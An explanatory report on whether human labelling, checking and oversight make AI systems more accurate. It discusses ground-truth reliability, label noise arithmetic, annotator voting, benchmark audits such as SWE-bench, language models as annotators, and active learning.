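# Does human involvement in building, labelling and checking AI make it more accurate?

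## What counts as human involvement, and what is an accuracy gain measured against?

A human in the loop is a person who supplies input to an artificial intelligence (AI) system during its training or takes part in its decisions during use. The phrase means different things in different fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe three lineages that have since merged. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from examples), it is a person whose responses become training material. Some definitions are very broad. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) applies the term to oversight mechanisms at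 any point from data collection to the use of the finished model.

Whether human involvement makes AI more accurate is therefore several questions, and an answer to one can be useless for answering another. It helps to follow a single system from its data to its use.

### Where people act in one system

*Deep learning workflow in radiology* (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020) is a guide for radiologists. Its running example is a project using a model to find tumours in liver scans of patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the liver.

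People shape the model before anyone labels anything. Clinicians set the criteria for whose scans are included, and someone picks the right image sequences and discards scans with artefacts. A radiologist then labels each lesion by drawing a box around it or tracing its outline, and recording what it is, such as a cyst or a metastasis. Whoever assigns these labels is an annotator, and the annotator may now be a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) instead of a person. Training adjusts the scan-reading model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

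Experts can also add their knowledge directly. For example, they can choose the features, which are measurable properties of an image such as its texture or the spread of its brightness, and let the model learn how much each one matters. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current image readers, extract features themselves. Even so, *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to add expertise, including advice on which features to use and logical rules that constrain what the model learns.

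If the system also drafts the report, it needs radiologists' reports to imitate. People can then rate what it writes. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), two radiologists each judged 150 machine-generated statements about chest X-rays. The study used their judgments to check automatic labels, but developers can also use ratings in training, often as preference data, which is a record of which of two answers a rater judged better.

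Correcting a machine's first attempt is a different job again, and it can be a substantial one. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), language models proposed labels for 1,000 chest X-ray cases and radiologists reviewed them. In 619 cases most of the votes fell short of full agreement. (The category pooled outright disagreement with "agree mostly", because the radiologists had not used the two consistently.)

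Last, the hospital starts using the model, and somebody decides cases with it. Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for set-ups where the AI makes the decision and people step in to correct it. When a physician makes the decision and the AI advises, which can look the same from the outside, they call it "AI-in-the-loop", a usage that few others follow. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes a different distinction, between a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any output and a person outside the process who can stop or override it. A radiologist who must sign every reading is the first kind, even if they sign as a matter of routine and so don't check the model.

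### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer matches the reference answer. It counts every error equally, so medical studies usually also report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader clears.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. A program that always answers "no tumour" is right on 950 scans, so its accuracy is 95% and its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero. A model that finds 45 of the 50 tumours and clears 855 of the 950 healthy scans scores 90% on all three measures. The model's accuracy is lower than the program's, even though the model finds most of the tumours and the program finds none.

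Real tasks are often this lopsided. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that pathologists diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide, so a model can miss many of them and still score well overall. Accuracy can also rise while one kind of error becomes more common. A reader who flags more scans will normally catch more tumours but raise more false alarms, and whether accuracy rises or falls depends mostly on how common tumours are in the test set.

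### Who supplies the right answers

Calculating each of these figures requires a reference answer for every case. The set of reference answers is usually called ground truth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that developers use it to train the model and then to score it.

For the liver scans, the ground truth might come from tissue examined under a microscope, a later examination, another type of scan or what happened to the patient. Montagnon and colleagues list all of these and note that even tissue is imperfect, since a sample may not represent the whole lesion and pathologists differ in how they read it. For many tasks, nothing this reliable is available, and the reference answer is another expert's opinion.

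Experts differ a good deal. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha between individual readers ranged from 0.18 for nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts. Alpha is strict when most images are normal, so findings with an alpha near 0.3 still had raw agreement above 70%. Majority votes of two separate three-person panels agreed better, at 0.37 for nodules and 0.64 for fractures. Alpha for fractures rose further, to 0.75, when one reader's "present" was enough to count, because the usual problem with fractures is that people overlook them.

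Large public datasets often use labels that are less reliable than a panel's. Software extracts them from radiologists' routine reports, and *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that these reports tend to omit findings irrelevant to the immediate clinical question. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two radiologists check the public labels of 120 images from two widely used chest X-ray collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Poor images explain part of this, since when the two radiologists disagreed with each other, one had usually seen no finding or could not make it out.

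If the reference answers are opinions, then on Gitau's account 94% accuracy means that the model agrees with a particular group of experts 94% of the time. That is worth knowing, but it does not mean that the model is right about 94% of patients. The reference also limits how high anyone can score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, accuracy may not separate an expert from someone who labels at random. Hospitals face this problem when choosing software. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) ask how managers can assess a claim that a tool outperforms experts when the quality of expert work is so hard to measure.

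The choice of reference can decide whether a study finds a benefit. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same human decisions against two sets of labels. Fifty-one high-school students examined 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from a deliberately imperfect model. Against the labels from the images' public repository, the help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees also graded the images and placed 23 in the indeterminate middle of the scale. Against their grades for the other 27, the students' accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not a significant gain, and answering "positive" every time would have scored 77.8%.

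Fewer images make any gain harder to detect, so the second result does not prove that the help was useless. But the gain also lost statistical significance when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, whether they counted the indeterminate ones as healthy or as diseased. They do not claim that their panel was right and the repository wrong, since the panel's three readers agreed only modestly with one another. Their worry is that the model learned from the repository's labels and would repeat any systematic errors in them. Scoring students against those same labels would then reward them for accepting the model's errors and penalise them for rightly disagreeing.

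Sometimes the AI's own readings help set the standard it is measured against. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of animal X-rays in which the "correct" reading was the median opinion of the radiologists and the AI under test.

### Checking an answer and deciding what a good answer is

People in the loop check answers against a standard and also decide what that standard should be. Frederickson, in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, argues that researchers routinely report these two jobs as one. The paper is about reviews of medical literature done with AI help. Confirming that the software copied a figure correctly from a study is verification, because the correct figure is in the study. Deciding whether a borderline study belongs in the review is judgement, because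 it depends on the review's purpose and on whether wrongly including or wrongly excluding the study would do more harm.

The liver model needs people both to judge whether a box encloses the lesion and to decide how many false alarms the hospital should accept to catch one more tumour. A second radiologist can check the box, but no scan shows how many false alarms are acceptable, so on that question a second radiologist adds only another preference until someone states the rule. Frederickson offers a conceptual analysis and no experiment, but the distinction limits what any accuracy figure can show. Accuracy measures how well people and models hit a target, not whether people chose the target well. That choice is closer to a question of meaningful human control, the condition in which a system responds to human reasons and an identifiable person answers for what it does.

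### Three comparators

When a person and an AI work on the same cases, a study can compare their joint score with that of the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" to mean that the person with AI is more accurate than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the two together are more accurate than the better of them alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity".

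Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 70% of cases right, the AI alone gets 85%, and the radiologist using the AI gets 80%. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the combination is more accurate than the radiologist alone but less accurate than the AI alone. It is correct to say either that AI assistance raised accuracy by ten percentage points or that human involvement lowered it by five, depending on the baseline.

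Both patterns turn up in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

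Most studies cannot distinguish these outcomes because they never test the AI by itself. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated pooling of experiments on generative AI, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects (about 9%) came with a score for the AI alone. The omission is sometimes reasonable. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the practical question is whether the tool helps the doctor. But such a study provides no evidence that keeping the doctor improves accuracy.

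Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, on cases with known answers, so it can't help a radiologist decide whether to trust the model's reading of a new scan over their own. Complementarity is also purely relative. A pair that scores 50% where the person scores 40% and the model 45% meets the definition, even though that is too inaccurate for any hospital to want.

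None of these baselines fits annotators, because they are no longer involved when the model answers. To find out what labelling contributed, researchers have to compare a model trained with the human input to one trained with less of it, or with input from a cheaper source. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the number of examples and the budget.

### What the usual claim refers to

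When people say that human-in-the-loop training improves machine learning, they are usually making this comparison between models. In the standard form, called active learning, the model selects the examples where its predictions are least certain and people label them, to try to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that "human-in-the-loop" is a broad term but often refers to this general kind of interactive training, in which human input improves the AI.

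Writers then stretch the claim to cover people who review decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that online assurances that a human in the loop improves performance are so common that they dominate AI-generated search summaries. The claim appears in academic writing too. *Positive psychology 4.0*, in arguing for keeping psychologists at the decision points of AI-driven care, asserts that hybrid systems "consistently outperform either humans or AI alone" in clinical prediction. This treats complementarity as a general rule, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of humans or AI alone.

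When someone claims that human involvement makes AI more accurate, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the claim is about training or use. A radiologist who labels 500 well-chosen scans for training may improve every reading the model gives afterwards. If the radiologist instead reviews the finished model's readings, the model stays the same and only individual decisions change, some from wrong to right and some from right to wrong.

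## Do better human labels make a model more accurate?

Better human labels usually make a model more accurate, but the size of the gain depends on what kind of mistakes, or label noise, the old labels contained. If the mistakes are random, a developer can mostly compensate by collecting more examples, which makes training more expensive. If annotators keep making the same mistake, the model learns it, and more examples from the same annotators won't correct it.

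### What random errors cost

Suppose half of the liver scans show a tumour, and tumours make a scan 10 units brighter on average. With perfect labels, the scans marked "tumour" are on average 10 units brighter than those marked "healthy", and the model can learn from that difference. If the annotator gets one label in five wrong at random, 80% of the scans marked "tumour" contain one, but so do 20% of those marked "healthy". The average difference between the two groups then falls to 6 units.

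In general, if random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, the difference shrinks to (1 − 2e) of its original size, while the natural variation between scans stays the same. The precision of an average grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to see the difference as clearly as before.

| Labels flipped | Signal left | Examples needed, relative to perfect labels |
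|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information and more data doesn't help. Below that, the most common label for any type of scan is still the right one, so a large, noisy dataset can do as well as a small, clean one. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their models still read the digits with over 90% accuracy. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, so they largely cancelled out.

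Label errors in a test set distort a model's score without making the model itself worse. Suppose a model is right on 95% of scans, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. The model's answer matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of scans) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), so its measured accuracy is 86%. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. A model that is right on 90% of scans would score 82%, so the first model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to four.

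A bigger test set with the same label error rate makes the 86% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 95%. A developer who knows the label error rate can calculate the true accuracy as (0.86 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.95, but otherwise needs better labels.

### When errors follow a pattern

All of this assumes that the annotators' mistakes are random. Suppose instead that one scan in ten shows a tumour so small that the annotators always mark the scan as healthy. A model trained on these labels learns to mark scans with small tumours as healthy too.

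If the same annotators label the test set, the score doesn't reveal the problem. A model that copies the annotators perfectly scores 100%, although it is right on only 90% of scans. A second model that finds every small tumour but makes mistakes on 5% of scans, all without small tumours, is right on 95%. It scores only 85%, because its correct answers on the small tumours are counted as errors, so the more accurate model ranks lower. Fixing this requires labels from a source that doesn't miss the same tumours, such as tissue samples or later scans. Baltay and colleagues raised the same concern about scoring students against the labels that had trained their AI assistant.

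Real label noise usually falls between the two. Annotators make more mistakes on difficult or ambiguous cases, so their errors are neither evenly spread nor perfectly consistent.

### Combining several annotators

The usual way to reduce random mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five annotators, the majority is right in 94.2%. By the rule above, moving from one annotator to three would cut the number of examples needed from 2.8 times to 1.6 times what perfect labels would require.

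Adding annotators helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose one scan in ten misleads every annotator, and on the rest each annotator is independently right 89% of the time. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three is now right in only 87% of cases and the majority of five in 89%. Adding more annotators can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Majority voting also gives careless and careful annotators the same vote. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, without needing to know the right answers. It works as follows:

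1. Take the majority answer in each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each type of case. One radiologist might miss 30% of tumours but almost never flag a healthy scan.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer in every case, giving more weight to the annotators who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

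In the simplest version, with two equally common classes, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and someone who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one annotator of the first kind can outvote three of the second. Someone who marks every scan "healthy" gets no weight, because their answer doesn't depend on the scan.

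The method's weakness is that it judges annotators against a consensus it has estimated itself. It also assumes that, for a given true answer, annotators make errors independently. If most annotators miss small tumours, the one who finds them will look unreliable and lose influence. Including a few questions with known answers helps. *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) used such questions to estimate how reliable online workers were. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, weighting workers by their estimated reliability raised accuracy by about four percentage points over simple voting.

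If labellers' typical mistake is to overlook something, majority vote may be the wrong rule. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists agreed best on fractures when a fracture counted as present if even one reader marked it present.

### What happens when people relabel the same data

The cleanest test of better labels changes only the labels and keeps the images and model the same. Wei, Zhu and colleagues ran such a test in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022). They paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Three workers labelled each image. The researchers then trained the same type of network on different versions of the labels, treating the original labels as correct.

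| Training labels | Labels wrong | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | none, by definition | about 93% |
| Majority of three workers | about 9% | about 88% |
| One worker per image | about 17% | about 85% |
| A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | about 40% | about 78% |

Better labels made the model more accurate. Adding two more opinions on each image raised its accuracy by about three percentage points, and using the original labels raised it by about eight. Wrong labels reduced accuracy by much less than their share of the data, as one would expect if many of the mistakes cancelled out. Voting helped less than it would have if the workers had made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong classes. The majority was wrong on 9% of images instead of about 6%, presumably because several workers misread some photographs in the same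 way.

Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones. The rule of thumb gives a rough answer. With annotators who are wrong 20% of the time, a single label is worth 0.36 of a perfect one, and a majority of three is worth 0.63 but costs three times as much. If unlabelled scans are free, it is better to label new ones once each. If obtaining a scan costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it, three opinions on each scan are the better buy. This applies to training data only. Labelling more test cases once each doesn't remove the bias in a test score, so a test set justifies repeated labelling much sooner. (A developer can also spend the budget on carefully chosen examples, which is a separate question.)

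The same arithmetic applies to experts and crowds. A label from an expert who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 0.81 of a perfect label, or 2.25 times as much as one from a worker who is wrong 20% of the time. If the expert charges ten times as much per label, the crowd is better value. Experiments by Snow and colleagues also support using crowds. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of about four non-expert labels per headline matched the quality of one expert's label.

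That result wouldn't hold for tasks where untrained people share a misunderstanding. For example, four people who have never seen a liver metastasis won't recognise one by voting. The result also depends on experts agreeing on the right answer, and for many tasks they don't.

### Errors in test sets that people had already checked

Even widely used test sets contain labelling mistakes. In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag labels in ten popular test sets that were unlikely given trained models' predictions, then asked online workers to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

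Once the labels were corrected, smaller networks often did better than larger ones on the mislabelled images, probably because the larger networks had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes more closely. A developer who chose a model by its score on the original labels could therefore choose the wrong one.

More recent audits have looked at SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see. These tests take the place of labels and come from the people who originally fixed the bug.

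OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually thorough attempt to clean up the collection. Ninety-three software developers passed an entry test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled, then screened 1,699 of the collection's problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings rather than the majority, so one serious objection was enough to remove a problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

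The same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a best score of 16% on the original collection and 33.2% on the new one. The new collection has an easier mix of problems, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed problems that nobody could solve fairly.

Even so, many flawed problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

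The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the tests covered three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one.

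The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 may contain more. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have been real.

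Models could also pass faulty tests by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. All the leading models it examined, including those from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks, which is evidence that they had seen them in training. Because faulty tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, no simple correction like the one for random errors can recover the true figure.

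OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral auditor, but it published examples that readers can check. It recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

Human checking clearly improved SWE-bench, but three careful reviewers per problem weren't enough to make it reliable. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could focus on problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. Checking a model's failures is a useful way to find bad labels, but it mostly finds those that make the model seem less accurate than it is. An audit that examines only failures will miss cases where the model makes the same mistake as the label.

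### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that developers used to pay people for. They are cheap and more consistent than most groups of annotators. It is harder to tell whether their labels are more accurate, because many studies use questions of interpretation, where the ground truth is itself somebody's opinion.

The most favourable result comes from *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025). Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as concluding from a single failed interview that you will never get a job. The study used 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists. Human annotators had already labelled the messages, but when two annotators had labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label each message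 five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs.

They then trained one classifier on the human labels and another on GPT-4's labels. They scored both by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.838 at detecting whether a message contained any distortion, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.768. Their scores for naming the main distortion were 0.559 and 0.384, respectively.

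However, each classifier was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels. The result shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, which would also be true of labels that were consistently wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4's labels still come out ahead after they adjust for chance agreement, but the classifiers are still scored against different labels. The researchers also removed from both sets the messages that GPT-4 labelled too inconsistently across runs, which may have made the test easier for the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels.

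The study also had three people with training in psychology, one of them a co-author, judge 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the human annotators had disagreed. The judges didn't know which labels were GPT-4's. Their preferences split almost evenly, and they agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.20 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). One of them rejected both labels 45% of the time. So there is no good evidence here that GPT-4's labels were more or less accurate than the human ones. Many of the messages described events but not what the writer thought about them, and better annotators can't supply that missing information.

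Consistent labels can also be a sign of failure. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. Human annotators' labels served as ground truth for 500 of the comments, of which they marked 46 as hateful and 35 as sarcastic. On average, the models missed about 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones because they defaulted to "No", "Neutral" and "Other".

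On a larger shared sample, all four models answered "No" to sarcasm for 96% of the comments. Despite this high agreement, kappa was about zero, so the models agreed on which comments were sarcastic no more often than chance would predict. Accuracy was similarly misleading for models trained on these labels. The best of them reached about 92% accuracy at detecting sarcasm when compared with the human labels, but answering "No" every time would have scored 93%.

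The instructions probably contributed to the collapse, since they told the models to choose "No", "Neutral" or "Other" when unsure. Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule, but they didn't test the models without it, and the human annotators worked from the same instructions. The models' results also varied. Claude marked 33 comments as sarcastic, close to the human total of 35, though they may not have been the same comments. It labelled 231 comments as negative, while people labelled 90 that way.

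Another study of Bengali hate speech, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), also found unreliable labels. It compared labels from 17 language models with human labels on 5,000 comments. The models' labels changed when the researchers made small changes to the instructions or told the model to adopt a different identity, such as "male" or "female". Larger models weren't reliably better. But the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, are several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

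Language models can label text more accurately than human trainees. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 linguistics students to classify sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation they expressed: emotion, judgement of a person's behaviour or appreciation of a thing. The students had trained for a semester, but none was a native English speaker. The ground truth was one senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences.

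Agreement with that researcher, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for the models than for the students in all three categories:

| Category | Students | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Judgement | 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

On the simpler question of whether a sentence was evaluative at all, the students scored 0.30 and the models 0.30 to 0.35. All of these figures are low, and Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' were reliable enough for training a classifier. Better instructions could prevent some of the students' disagreements. For example, the guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated openly or what it implied.

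The researchers also trained one of the models further on part of the senior researcher's labels. This raised its F1 for spotting evaluative sentences from 0.69 to 0.77, but its F1 for emotion fell from 0.74 to 0.17. The drop is partly because the retrained model had the harder task of handling sentences with several labels at once. Still, a few hundred expert labels were enough to teach the model the broad distinction but not the finer ones.

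Some researchers try to improve machine labels by having several models vote, as they would with human annotators. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, combined language models to label posts about the 2024 US election with categories such as conspiracy, satire and speculation. The best combinations of models agreed with each other more than the best sets of human annotators did, with an average alpha of 0.70 against 0.62. The study treated online workers' labels on 1,000 posts as correct. By that standard, the models found between 68% (satire) and 90% (speculation) of the posts in each category. Those percentages don't account for false alarms, so a model could raise them by applying a label more freely.

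Voting among models has the same weakness as voting among people, and it is probably worse. Models learn from overlapping text, so they may share many mistakes. Five runs of GPT-4 are closer to one annotator asked five times than to five annotators. High agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement between people who worked separately.

### When annotators see the model's label first

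One compromise is to let the model propose labels and have people correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations using a list of themes. The main part used 200 excerpts from small-group discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels. Some workers saw only the excerpt and others also saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

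Workers who saw no suggestions chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen its text suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were identical in both calculations, so all of the improvement came from the change in the human labels used as ground truth. The F1 of Llama, an open model, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it supplied the suggestions.

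The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data; with the suggestions on screen, the majority found 19. Full agreement among the five workers on GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted, which a researcher could easily mistake for better labelling.

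This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, the unassisted workers often disagreed, and some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues also used non-specialists, and experts might resist the suggestions more. But however good such labels are for training, they can't provide an independent test of the model that suggested them. The suggestions also didn't save time. Unassisted workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt and assisted workers averaged between 66 and 91, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

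A much smaller trial, in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. Two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 Polish texts, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Without the model's labels, their agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so Langner and colleagues had them correct the model's labels for the next 160 texts. With only two annotators and 40 texts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured agreement, not accuracy, and two people who accept the same wrong label still agree. Accepting a machine's wrong answers is called automation bias, and it is especially hard to notice during labelling because the accepted answer becomes the ground truth.

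## Does it help to let the model choose which examples people label?

Letting the model choose can reduce the number of labels it needs, but the reduction is usually modest and hard to predict. In many experiments, labelling a random selection worked just as well. Which examples people label also matters less than it used to, because a language model can now label a whole collection for less than people charge to label a small part of it.

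This method, called active learning, appeals to developers because many labels do little to improve a model. If a model already recognises large liver tumours, labelling another hundred scans of them will barely help. A radiologist's time is better spent labelling scans for which the model's prediction is highly uncertain.

### How active learning works

1. People label a small set of examples, and the developer trains a first model on them.
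2. The model scores every example in the unlabelled pool for how useful its label is likely to be.
3. People label the batch with the highest scores.
4. The developer adds the new labels to the training set and retrains the model, often from scratch.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model is accurate enough or the budget runs out. In a survey of language-processing practitioners, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), time and budget were much more common reasons to stop than any statistical rule.

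Methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples for which the model's prediction is least certain. One measure of this is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. A scan that the model rates 51% likely to show a tumour has a margin of 2 percentage points, while one rated 95% has a margin of 90. Another is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. With only two possible answers, both measures rank the scans in the same order.

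Committee methods train several models on different samples of the labelled data, then pick the examples on which the models disagree for people to label. If ten models split five to five on a scan, the radiologist labels it before a scan on which all ten agree.

Diversity sampling picks examples unlike those already labelled, so that everything in the pool has a labelled example nearby. This avoids filling a whole batch with near-identical scans. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes the two intuitions behind such methods, that a label should rule out as many candidate models as possible and that labelling should use natural clusters in the data.

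### The saving in an ideal case

Suppose 1,000 scans are sorted by brightness, and every scan above some unknown cut-off shows a tumour while none below it does. Someone labelling scans at random can be sure of the exact cut-off only after labelling the scans just above and just below it. To have a 90% chance of labelling both, they would need to label about 950 scans.

Starting in the middle is much quicker. If scan 500 is healthy, the cut-off must be higher, so the next scan to label is number 750. Each label halves the range, so ten are enough for 1,000 scans, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a general version of this result, in which at most log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can replace m random ones.

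The advantage is smaller if an approximate cut-off is enough. Ten random labels typically leave about 180 scans between the brightest known healthy scan and the faintest known tumour. Putting the cut-off in the middle of that gap misclassifies about 45 scans on average, so the model is already about 95% accurate. With 100 random labels, it is about 99.5% accurate.

### Why real data seldom give this saving

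Halving relies on every answer being right. If the annotator gets one label in ten wrong at random, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 35%, and an early mistake can misplace the cut-off by hundreds of scans. *Active Learning* (2020), a review of the theory, notes that the halving method works poorly with even a little noise in the labels. Having several people label each scan helps, but it adds back some of the labelling that halving avoids. The scans nearest the cut-off are often the hardest for people, so the model tends to select the ones annotators are most likely to mislabel.

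Real classes also overlap, so no single cut-off separates them perfectly. The same review reports that active learning typically loses its exponential advantage when this happens, although it may still save some labels.

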